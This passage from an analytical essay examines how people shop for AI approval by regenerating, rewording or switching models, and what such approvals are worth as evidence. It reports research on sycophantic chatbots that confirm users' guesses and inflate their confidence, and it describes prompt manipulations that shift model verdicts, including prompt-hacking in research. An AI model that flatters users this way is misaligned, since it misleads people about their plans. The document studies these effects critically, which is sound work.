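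The case for the friendly source also depends on how he is biased. Montanari and Nunnari note that the kind of bias can determine which side a rational person should consult. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) distinguish bias by commission, where a source may report something false, from bias by omission, where it may fail to report something that would reveal the truth. The experts in the urn experiment are biased by commission.

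Suppose two advisors never say anything false. One usually mentions a plan's merits and seldom its faults, and the other does the opposite. A principal who already favors the plan should ask the second. If there is a serious fault, the second advisor will probably mention it, while the first will probably keep quiet and let her go ahead. Calvert's argument therefore supports consulting friends who would object if they saw a problem, but not friends too polite to mention it.

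A friend may also know less than a critic, or know only what the person they advise already knows. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an aligned advisor whose information is poorer or redundant, a better-informed advisor with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may do best to first drop the aligned advisor, because this keeps the informed one truthful, and to replace the informed advisor only when the bias grows further.

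### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Someone seeking advice may not know how good her advisors are, and often never finds out whether their advice was right, so she might judge them by how often they agree with her. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, explain why this can work. If two people answer independently and both do better than chance, they tend to agree on the correct answer, and their separate mistakes make agreement less likely.

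On questions with two possible answers, suppose the principal is right with probability p and the advisor with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the principal is right 70 percent of the time, an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time will agree with her on 54 percent of questions, and one who is right 90 percent of the time will agree on 66 percent. In these cases, the advisor who agrees more is the better one. But an advisor who just repeats her answers agrees with her every time and is right only 70 percent of the time, so by this measure he would look better than the one who is right 90 percent of the time. The same problem arises, less severely, if the advisor shares a bias with her or adjusts his advice to what she already believes.

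In nine experiments with 360 participants after exclusions, Jaquiery and Yeung let people get to know two computerized advisors and then choose between them. The participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or whether historical events happened before or after a given date. Even when they never learned the right answers, they could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, but they also favored advisors who tended to agree with them. Participants who had received feedback overwhelmingly chose an accurate advisor over an agreeable one. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person. Someone planning a major reorganization usually has no such feedback, because she may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

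A chatbot that adapts to the user does not meet the condition of independence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyze a user who states a hypothesis and gets examples the chatbot generated to fit it. The chatbot would have produced such examples whether the hypothesis was true or false, so they are not evidence for it. A user who takes them for independent evidence will still grow more and more confident in whatever hypothesis they happened to propose first. Batista and Griffiths prove, however, that averaged over many such users, an exchange leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged.

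In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Among those who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule. Only 5.9 percent found it with the chatbot's default behavior, about the same as when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess (8.4 percent). The default chatbot also raised participants' confidence about as much as the versions instructed to be agreeable.

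### One approval out of several attempts

Shopping for agreement weakens the evidence even if every answer is sincere and no advisor adapts to the principal. The same neutral advisor approves a good plan with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If the principal this time has no idea whether her plan is good, the odds that it is are 1. A single yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, so the odds become 7/3 and her confidence rises to 70 percent. A single no has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7, which lowers her confidence to 30 percent.

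Now suppose she asks up to three times and stops at the first yes, and that each answer is independent of the others given whether the plan is good. Out of 1,000 good plans and 1,000 bad ones, 700 good plans and 300 bad ones get a yes on the first try. On the second try, 70 percent of the remaining 300 good plans and 30 percent of the remaining 700 bad ones get a yes, which is 210 of each. The same percentages apply on the third try to the plans still left.

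| What happened | Good plans | Bad plans | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on the first try | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| No, then yes | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| Two noes, then yes | 63 | 147 | 30% |
| Three noes | 27 | 343 | 7% |

If the principal received two refusals before her yes, she should be 30 percent confident, less than before she asked anyone. The yes cancels only one of the refusals, so by Bayes' rule her odds are (3/7) × (3/7) × (7/3) = 3/7. After three refusals and a yes, as in the benefits office, she would be about 16 percent confident if all four answers were independent.

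An outsider, such as a board member, may hear only that she got an approval. If he knows she was prepared to ask three times, he should count every plan approved on any try. That is 973 good plans (700 + 210 + 63) and 657 bad ones (300 + 210 + 147), so the chance that hers is good is 973 ÷ 1,630, about 60 percent.

The same calculation works for any number of tries. A good plan fails n times in a row with probability 0.3ⁿ and a bad one with probability 0.7ⁿ. From even odds, therefore,

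chance that the plan is good, given at least one yes in n tries = (1 − 0.3ⁿ) ÷ [(1 − 0.3ⁿ) + (1 − 0.7ⁿ)]

| Tries allowed (n) | Good plans that get a yes | Bad plans that get a yes | What the outsider should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 65.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83.2% | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97.2% | 51% |

With ten tries, nearly every bad plan also gets approved, so the approval is barely evidence. If the principal would have kept asking until they got a yes, a yes was certain from the start, and the outsider's estimate should stay at 50 percent.

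Two people can look at the same approval and correctly reach 30 and 60 percent because they have different information. The outsider doesn't know whether the yes came on the first, second or third try, so his 60 percent is an average of 70, 50 and 30 percent, weighted by how often each case occurs. The principal knows that it came on the third, so her figure is 30 percent. It would be a mistake for her to adopt his figure, because she would be ignoring what she knows.

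Her intention to stop at the first yes doesn't affect her own conclusion, because two noes followed by a yes are just as probable for a given plan whether she meant to stop there or ask ten more times. The stopping rule matters to the outsider because it determines which approvals reach him. If he could see the two noes, he would also arrive at 30 percent.

The outsider often doesn't know how many times she asked. If he assumes she asked once, he will give the plan a 70 percent chance of being good when the full record supports 30 percent. If he suspects repeated asking, he will also discount approvals reported by honest principals. Suppose half of all principals ask only once, as a matter of principle, and the other half are prepared to ask up to ten times to get an approval. Of 1,000 good plans, 850 would then come to him with an approval, and so would about 636 of 1,000 bad ones. He should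 give each approved plan a 57 percent chance of being good, even though the chance is 70 percent for approved plans from principals who asked only once.

### Asking the same model again

The calculation so far treats each answer as an independent judgment of the plan. This is a poor assumption when the principal asks the same model again, though it might be roughly true of consultants who work separately. Asking again mainly shows how likely the model is to say yes to this question. The principal could learn that probability exactly and still not know whether the model was right about the plan.

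Suppose that a chatbot leans toward yes on 75 percent of good plans and 25 percent of bad ones. Each time it is asked, it says yes with probability 0.9 if it leans toward yes and 0.1 if it leans toward no. A single answer is as informative as before, because good plans get a yes with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and bad plans with probability 0.3. Ten yeses in a row from independent advisors would make the principal more than 99.9 percent confident. Ten from this chatbot would make her only 75 percent confident, and more wouldn't raise that, because they show only that it leans toward yes, which it also does on a quarter of bad plans.

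Repeated noes from this chatbot also have a limited effect. After three, her confidence is about 25 percent, and more would hardly change it. Two noes and a yes still leave her at 30 percent, the same as with independent advisors, because the chatbot most probably leans toward no and said yes by chance.

Each extra try weakens the outsider's confidence in a yes less than it would if the answers were independent. If the principal was prepared to regenerate ten times, a yes should leave the outsider 55 percent confident in the plan rather than 51, because a chatbot that leans toward no is less likely to end up saying yes. If the chatbot always repeats itself, regenerating never changes the answer, and a yes still justifies 70 percent confidence. Regenerating until the chatbot says yes works only because part of its answer is random and unrelated to the plan.

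A user who keeps asking can get a yes from a model that almost always rejects her plan. If the chance of a yes is 5 percent per try, the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51 percent for 14 tries and 90 percent for 45. A yes on the fourteenth try should not raise her opinion of the plan, since thirteen rejections and one approval are about what one would expect from a model that rejects it 95 percent of the time.

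Experiments on questions with known answers support this picture. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined why a model's repeated wrong answers so often agree. They calculated how much agreement to expect if a model had fixed preferences for each question and drew every answer separately from them. This accounted for practically all of the agreement in five models with downloadable weights. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81 to 93 percent on multiple-choice science questions and 59 to 78 percent on competition mathematics, and differences between the runs could explain the rest.

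An AI that answers a question wrongly tends to repeat the mistake when asked again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers, with 50 samples for each question in a run. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in about three quarters of cases, and in 48 percent of those cases the shared answer was wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that four of a DeepSeek model's nine wrong answers to trivia questions came back in all three further generations.

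Newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with this reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the models wrong less often, but in all ten comparisons it also made two separate wrong answers more likely to contain the same mistake. On one mathematics test, that chance rose from 30 to 49 percent for the larger model.

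### Asking different models

Switching to another model can add real information, as far as the second model makes different mistakes from the first. Researchers measure this with the average correlation r between the errors of k advisors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of independent advisors is then

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

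As k grows, this approaches 1/r, so adding similar advisors soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent judges of the same quality.

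By the same formula, regenerating an answer adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, made juries by sampling one model several times. For the Qwen3 models, the error correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test, so five answers were worth less than 1.1 independent ones. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. The MiniMax models' errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but five of their answers were still worth only about 1.3 to 1.4 independent ones.

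The best models from competing companies are poor second opinions on each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time on one standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Top models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models from a single provider.

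Adding five weaker, openly available models to six of the strongest raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the top three models was still the most accurate on that test. Adding a model that makes different errors helps only if it doesn't also make too many additional ones. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

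As a rough illustration, suppose advisors say yes 70 percent of the time when a principal is right and 30 percent of the time when she is wrong. Three yeses from independent advisors would raise her confidence from 50 to 93 percent. If the three are worth only 1.4 independent advisors, the likelihood ratio is about (7/3)^1.4 rather than (7/3)³, and her confidence should rise only to about 77 percent, slightly more than the 70 percent she would have after one yes.

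In one study, changing the prompt seemed to help less than switching to another model family. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions, and together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A principal will therefore probably learn less by rewording her question for the same model than by asking a model from another family.

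A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but someone without the answer key could not have known which one to believe. Someone who asks several models and picks the one that agrees with her has no better way of finding the right one.

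Still, asking different models is better than asking one model repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways to choose the best of 12 answers one model wrote for each problem. On every test with room for improvement, choosing by agreement among different models gave the right answer more often than choosing by agreement among the model's own answers, by up to 20 percentage points.

Still, a yes from a second model doesn't erase the first model's no. If the two are equally competent, their answers cancel out and leave the principal where she started. Suppose she has three noes from the chatbot in the earlier example, then gets a yes from a second model whose errors are entirely unrelated to the chatbot's. The three noes count for little more than one, so she is at about 44 percent rather than 16. Even in this generous case, she should be slightly less confident than before she first asked.

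### The refusal that shopping discards

Asking any advisor repeatedly has much the same effect as asking a friendly one. Given three tries, the neutral advisor approves 97 percent of good plans and 66 percent of bad ones at least once, close to the earlier friendly advisor's 95 and 60 percent. A defender of repeated asking could therefore appeal to Calvert, since three refusals in a row despite such favorable odds give the principal an especially strong reason to drop the plan.

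This defense works for a principal who is already confident and would really stop after three refusals. If she starts out 80 percent confident and the answers are independent, going ahead unless all three are refusals makes her right about 85 percent of the time, up from 80 percent if she asks nobody. But the rule is bad for an undecided principal. If she starts at even odds, she is right 70 percent of the time when she asks once and obeys. If she instead goes ahead after any yes, she is right 66 percent of the time with three tries, 58 percent with five and 51 percent with ten.

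It also fails if she regenerates the answer. With the chatbot that has a fixed leaning, no number of refusals could bring the confident principal's estimate below 57 percent, so she would go ahead whatever it answered. For advice to change her decision, she would need an advisor that makes different errors, or a friendlier one whose single no is enough to stop her.

The friendly advisor in the first table was such a person. Asking him once and accepting his answer raised her share of correct decisions from 80 to 84 percent, and the whole gain came from the bad plans he persuaded her to drop. If she keeps asking until he approves, she drops none of the bad plans and is right 80 percent of the time, the same as if she had never consulted him.

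## How far regenerating, rewording and switching models can change the answer

Asking an AI for another opinion costs almost nothing. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral dilemmas to five leading models, three times with their reasoning mode on and three times with it off. Generating the roughly 3,000 answers, each with a verdict and two or three sentences of explanation, took about an hour and cost about $30, or one cent per answer. At that price, a consultant's hypothetical hourly fee of $300 would buy 30,000 answers. Longer answers cost more, but someone with a chatbot subscription usually pays nothing extra for another reply until they reach a usage limit.

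Asking another person for an opinion can also be embarrassing. Broadview had to explain its disputed fee to each new accounting firm. A manager who approaches a third colleague after two refusals may have to explain why two weren't enough, and the first two may hear about it. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that exchanges with a chatbot are private, whereas other people can challenge an answer on a public forum. Nobody else sees the chatbot's first refusal, and a new conversation starts with no record of that refusal unless the chatbot has a memory feature.

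Starting a new conversation can change the answer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get a scarce kidney when one of them had a habit, such as smoking, that may have damaged their own kidneys. The models chose to decide at random 83 percent of the time when they worked through a series of such cases in one conversation, but only 64 percent of the time when each question came in a new conversation. The earlier answers seem to have kept the models choosing at random, although they concerned related cases rather than the same case repeated. A principal who starts a new conversation removes the influence of earlier answers, along with the record of the refusal.

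### Regenerating the answer

Models usually give the same answer each time they are asked a question that calls for a verdict. In Madur's test, each model judged the 100 dilemmas three times, and its yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 of them, depending on the model and mode. Kim and colleagues took 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from real chatbot conversations and put each to five models ten times. The models answered 90 to 97 percent of them consistently.

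A set of ten answers could count as consistent under that measure and still contain contradictions, because the answers only had to support each other well enough on average. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one answer that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a validated domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Graders rated both answers highly. Llama 4 was the most consistent model, but it also gave the worst advice.

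Hosseini and colleagues report lower figures. They ran each model ten times on every version of the kidney case, with reasoning on and off where the model allowed it. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer in 63 to 84 percent of runs. But the models answered on five- or seven-point scales, where moving from "agree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a different answer, so these figures don't measure how often models reversed their position. Both the highest figure, on a five-point scale, and the lowest, on a seven-point scale, come from questions about whether the patient was responsible for the habit. The researchers also used a setting that encourages varied answers.

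Tests with only a few repeats can miss a rare yes. A model that approves a plan one time in 20 has about a 60 percent chance of refusing it in all ten runs of a test, which would make it look consistent.

Answers vary far more when the question is open. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They asked each question three times, usually a couple of hours apart, then compared the answers in pairs, measuring the share of all the products named in two answers that appeared in both. This overlap averaged 18 percent for ChatGPT, 29 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for AI Overviews. If two ChatGPT answers each list five products, an 18 percent overlap means they share one or two. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the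 researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

For 27 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the service, the three answers also disagreed on whether to call any product the best. A manager who asks which supplier to use can therefore probably get her favorite recommended by asking a few more times, since several suppliers may be reasonable choices. It is harder to get a yes to a plan that the model advises against.

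### Rewording the question

The director also rewrote her question to open with the backlog. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how much such changes matter, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered every post in 11 ways meant to preserve the conflict. Four other models then judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. A verdict on an altered post counted as a flip if it differed from the same model's majority verdict in three runs on the original.

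Three of the alterations were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two changed the viewpoint. One retold the story in the third person, about "the main person", and the other kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" The remaining six added a short persuasive cue, such as a remark that the narrator's friends took their side.

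| Model | Any disagreement in three runs on the original post | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint changes | Flips after persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

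Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts about as often as asking again did. But GPT-4.1 and Claude changed their verdicts more often after a surface edit than when asked the same question again. The comparison also understates the effect of the edits, because three runs of the same prompt have more chances to disagree than a single new answer has to differ from the majority. Even trivial changes in wording therefore seem to have a small effect of their own.

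Someone who tries several versions of a question can have a better chance of changing the answer than the average effect of one edit suggests. Three surface edits tested on four models gave each dilemma 12 chances to flip, and about 41 percent of the dilemmas flipped at least once. If the flips had been spread across dilemmas at random, about 61 percent would have, so some dilemmas flipped repeatedly.

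Many flips would not help a person seeking approval. Some only change the verdict from "the other party is at fault" to "nobody is", and both verdicts clear the narrator. Across all 11 alterations, 12.4 percent of verdicts flipped, and 58 percent of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. Flips of this kind make up about 7 percent of all judgments and include changes both for and against the narrator.

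Changing the viewpoint had the largest effect of the three kinds of alteration. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, and the plainer first-person version flipped 21.3 percent. Verdicts tended to move from blaming one side to blaming both or neither. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of narrator can alter how clearly a reader sees someone's intentions. They also adapted the instructions to each format, so the story was not the only thing that changed.

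Viewpoint also mattered in a different task. Chen, Chen and Li (*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, 2026) showed eight models an opinion and a reply to it, and asked whether the reply would change the mind of the person who wrote the opinion. All eight were harder to persuade as outside observers than when they played that person.

The persuasive cues did not always help the narrator. When a post asserted the narrator's innocence, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. The altered version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The verdicts from three of the four models changed from blaming nobody to blaming him, and Claude's response described him as paternalistic. Mentioning the other party's past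 bad behavior shifted the most blame away from the narrator, but it also gave the model new evidence.

This suggests that a principal won't necessarily get a model to agree by sounding sure of her plan. A model that always sided with the user would have cleared the narrators who defended themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think the models treated self-defense as a reason for suspicion and self-criticism as honest disclosure.

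The format of the request also affected the verdict. In a separate test with 1,200 posts, some of them altered, the researchers compared three structured ways of asking. One asked for a verdict and then an explanation, another reversed the order, and the third put the instructions in the system prompt, where operators give a model standing instructions. On average, any two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time.

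Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied, but their sampling probably exaggerates the difference. They picked equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories. Verdicts blaming the other party, which were the most stable, made up more than half of the full collection but only a quarter of the sample. The sample therefore had a larger share of posts on which models were likely to change their verdicts.

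When the models received the story without instructions, as they might in an ordinary chat, they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2 percent of cases, compared with 38.2 percent when the prompt required a verdict first. They often offered support and practical advice instead of a judgment. Another model had to infer the verdicts from these replies, and human annotators often disagreed on the exact category. But the annotators agreed 89 percent of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator, which makes the direction of the difference more believable. A principal who describes a plan and invites comments may therefore get a friendlier reply than one who asks for a decision.

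### Newer models and the wording of risk

The four models in the main experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Madur tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of dilemmas, each pair describing one situation in two different wordings. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the pairs, with its reasoning mode on or off.

Ten pairs are too few to show that the problem has gone away. A model that flipped on a quarter of all such pairs would still give matching answers on at least nine out of ten about 24 percent of the time. Madur's test is also closer to the surface edits than to the changes of viewpoint, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's older models flipped on only 7.5 percent of the surface edits. The test therefore gives no reason to think that newer models' answers don't depend on who tells the story.

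A larger test found that several newer models are sensitive to how a question describes risk. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which someone considered a risky step with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of success. One version of each question stated the chance of success and another the chance of failure, so "80% chance of success" became "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

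The answer changed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of comparisons. The rate was 63 percent for the older GPT-4o-mini, 33 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Random variation can't explain most of these changes. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time when identical wording was repeated and 34.3 percent of the time between the two versions.

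However, the models switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent of comparisons. Nearly all changes were to or from "uncertain". Stating the chance of success instead of the chance of failure turned a no into "uncertain" in about 20 percent of comparisons, and "uncertain" into a yes in about 10 percent.

If the director wrote that the system would decide 80 percent of cases correctly, instead of that it would get 20 percent wrong, she would be unlikely to turn a firm no into a yes. But she might well get an answer that no longer objects, and she could tell her board that it contained no clear warning.

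The effect nearly disappeared when the question stated both probabilities. The answers then differed in 6.7 percent of comparisons, about as often as when the wording was identical. Telling the models to work out the missing probability helped much less, and the answers still differed in 22.8 percent of comparisons. The models evidently gave too much weight to whichever probability the question stated.

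### Switching models

Switching models is usually more likely to change the answer than regenerating. Pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63 to 77 percent of the original Reddit posts, with an average of 71 percent. Each model gave the same verdict in all three of its own runs on at least 86 percent of the posts.

Madur's newer models agreed more, partly because the verdict was yes or no. With reasoning off, all five gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 dilemmas, so switching models would not have helped a user who wanted a different answer. They split on the other 21, usually three to two or four to one. In those splits, a user who disliked one model's answer could get the opposite answer from another.

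The disputed cases included autonomous weapons, predictive policing, gene editing in human embryos and some of the harder classic puzzles of moral philosophy. Many of the easier dilemmas are also textbook examples, and Madur warns that the models may have agreed on them because their training data contained the standard answers. An organization's own plan has no standard answer, so models might agree on it less often than the figure of 79 suggests.

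Turning on the reasoning mode is a milder switch, since the model stays the same. It changed the majority verdict on 1 percent of dilemmas for Claude and Gemini, and on 6 to 9 percent for the other three models. It also made the models agree somewhat more on the disputed dilemmas, although four previously unanimous dilemmas became disputed.

Hosseini and colleagues' results show that switching to a single unusual model can change the answer. Suppose a hospital manager wants an AI to say that the kidney should go to the patient without the harmful habit. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five gave this answer no more than 5 percent of the time in either mode. But GPT-5.4-mini gave it 59 percent of the time without reasoning and 46 percent with it, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 33 percent without reasoning and under 2 percent with it. The manager could ask most of the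 models many times without getting this answer, then get it from GPT-5.4-mini in one or two attempts.

### Combining the methods in research

Researchers who use AI to label texts can change both the prompt and the model, and they can judge success by whether the result is statistically significant. *Large Language Model Hacking*, by a team led by Joachim Baumann, measured how often they could get a false significant result. The paper defined LLM hacking as any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

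The team took 37 labeling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts for each task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. A hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They then checked whether each conclusion matched the one that human labels supported.

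For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to find it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3 percent.

These figures describe what a determined person could find, because one wrong result among all the combinations was enough to count. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations. Even if each combination had only an independent 5 percent chance of a false positive, the rate researchers conventionally accept, at least one false positive would occur 99 percent of the time. The 94.4 percent therefore reflects the number of attempts as well as the weakness of the models, some of which were very small. A researcher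 who picked one combination at random would reach a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time with the larger models and half the time with the smallest.

A statistical result built from thousands of labels is easier to change than one piece of advice, because a small share of the labels can decide it. So it doesn't follow that a principal can get approval for 94 percent of bad plans. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 sentences from each of two parties, and 300 in each group are right-wing. If a new prompt leads the model to count 41 more sentences from one party as right-wing, the difference becomes statistically significant at the 5 percent level, even if the other 1,959 labels, about 98 percent of the total, stay the same. If chance had already put one party 25 sentences ahead, 16 changed labels would be enough.

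A user who wants different advice has to change only a single answer, and chance alone may do this if the model is undecided. When a model produces a large set of labels, random errors tend to cancel out, so a false result usually requires errors that favor one group. A different prompt or model can introduce such errors, for example by treating every mention of taxes as right-wing when one party mentions taxes more often.

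Some advice to organizations does rest on many small judgments. If the director had a model grade 2,000 old case files to compare the AI system's errors with her caseworkers' errors, she could change the result as a researcher could, by trying several prompts and keeping the most favorable comparison. Her board might trust the resulting table of numbers more than a chatbot's opinion.

Kosch and Feger use the term *prompt-hacking* for deliberate LLM hacking done by rewording the prompt alone. They also coin PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"), by analogy with HARKing, in which researchers invent a hypothesis after seeing the results.

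In an opinion piece without experiments, Kosch and Feger argue that prompt-hacking is harder to expose than p-hacking because nobody can reliably reproduce a model's output. Baumann's team likewise found manipulated and honest analyses almost impossible to tell apart afterwards. They add that p-hacking changes how a researcher analyzes the data, while LLM hacking changes the data themselves, so someone could do both in the same study.

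### Close questions and clear ones

Whether any of these methods works depends largely on how close the question is for the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by asking each model about 200 of the unaltered dilemmas 15 times. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of answers that fall into the five verdict categories, then

normalized entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) ÷ ln 5

where a category with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it divides its answers equally among all five. A model that gives one verdict ten times and another five times scores about 0.40.

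In a statistical model fitted to the results, an alteration had a 15 to 25 percent chance of flipping the verdict at a score of 0.05, depending on the AI model, and a 35 to 55 percent chance at 0.40. A principal who gets mixed answers when she regenerates therefore also learns that rewording is more likely to change the verdict.

Baumann's team found the same pattern in research. The best predictor of a wrong conclusion was how close the result was to the threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, about 70 percent of conclusions were wrong. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. Rewording a prompt can still change the conclusion when a result is near the threshold, but careful wording did little to prevent errors there.

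Other answers hardly change. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the kidney question with five models, using different labels for the option of deciding randomly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose this option in every trial, even when its label was "decline to choose". Together, the five models chose it in 73 to 80 percent of trials when the label described a random choice, and in 59 percent when it was "decline to choose". That last label arguably describes a different decision, so some drop was reasonable.

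A question can be a close call for a model even when one answer is clearly better, and a model can firmly favor the wrong answer. The same kidney case was a close call for GPT-5.4-mini but not for most of the models. Human participants in an earlier study mostly gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, but most of the models did not.

Changing the facts of a case can change even firm opinions. When the patient in the kidney case had known the risks of the habit, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the illness at 5.1 on average on a seven-point scale. When the patient had neither known the risks nor had easy access to the information, the average fell to 2.1, and the share of answers giving the kidney to the other patient fell from 24 to 8 percent. Replacing smoking with heavy drinking or drug use made almost no difference. A sensible advisor would respond in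 the same way, because what the patient knew bears on blame and the type of habit doesn't.

A principal who gets a firm no can exploit this by describing a safeguard that her plan lacks, such as having a caseworker check every rejection. She may well get a yes, but it will apply to a different plan from the one she is proposing.

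## Whether users look for the AI that agrees, and what it does to their decisions

Users can often change an AI's answer by regenerating it, rewording the question or switching models, but that doesn't show how many do so to get approval. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot that agrees with her might still accept its first answer, or ask again only because that answer was vague. Even if she does collect approvals, she may make the same decision she would have made without them. Several recent experiments test whether people like agreeable AI and whether it affects their choices, but much less is known about whether people ask again to get agreement.

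### Liking an AI that agrees

People rate an AI more highly when it shares their opinion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 1,000 people in the UK for their views on a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with an assistant based on GPT-5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with them. The effects were modest. When opinions matched one standard deviation more closely, ratings of competence and trust were about 0.2 standard deviations higher, and satisfaction was 0.16 higher.

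Participants rated the assistants that disagreed with them as less persuasive, but changed their opinions more after talking to one. Some of this difference may be a statistical artifact. People whose first answers happened to be unusually favorable will tend to give more moderate ones the second time, whatever the assistant argued. This shift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them, and hides any persuasion if it agreed. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

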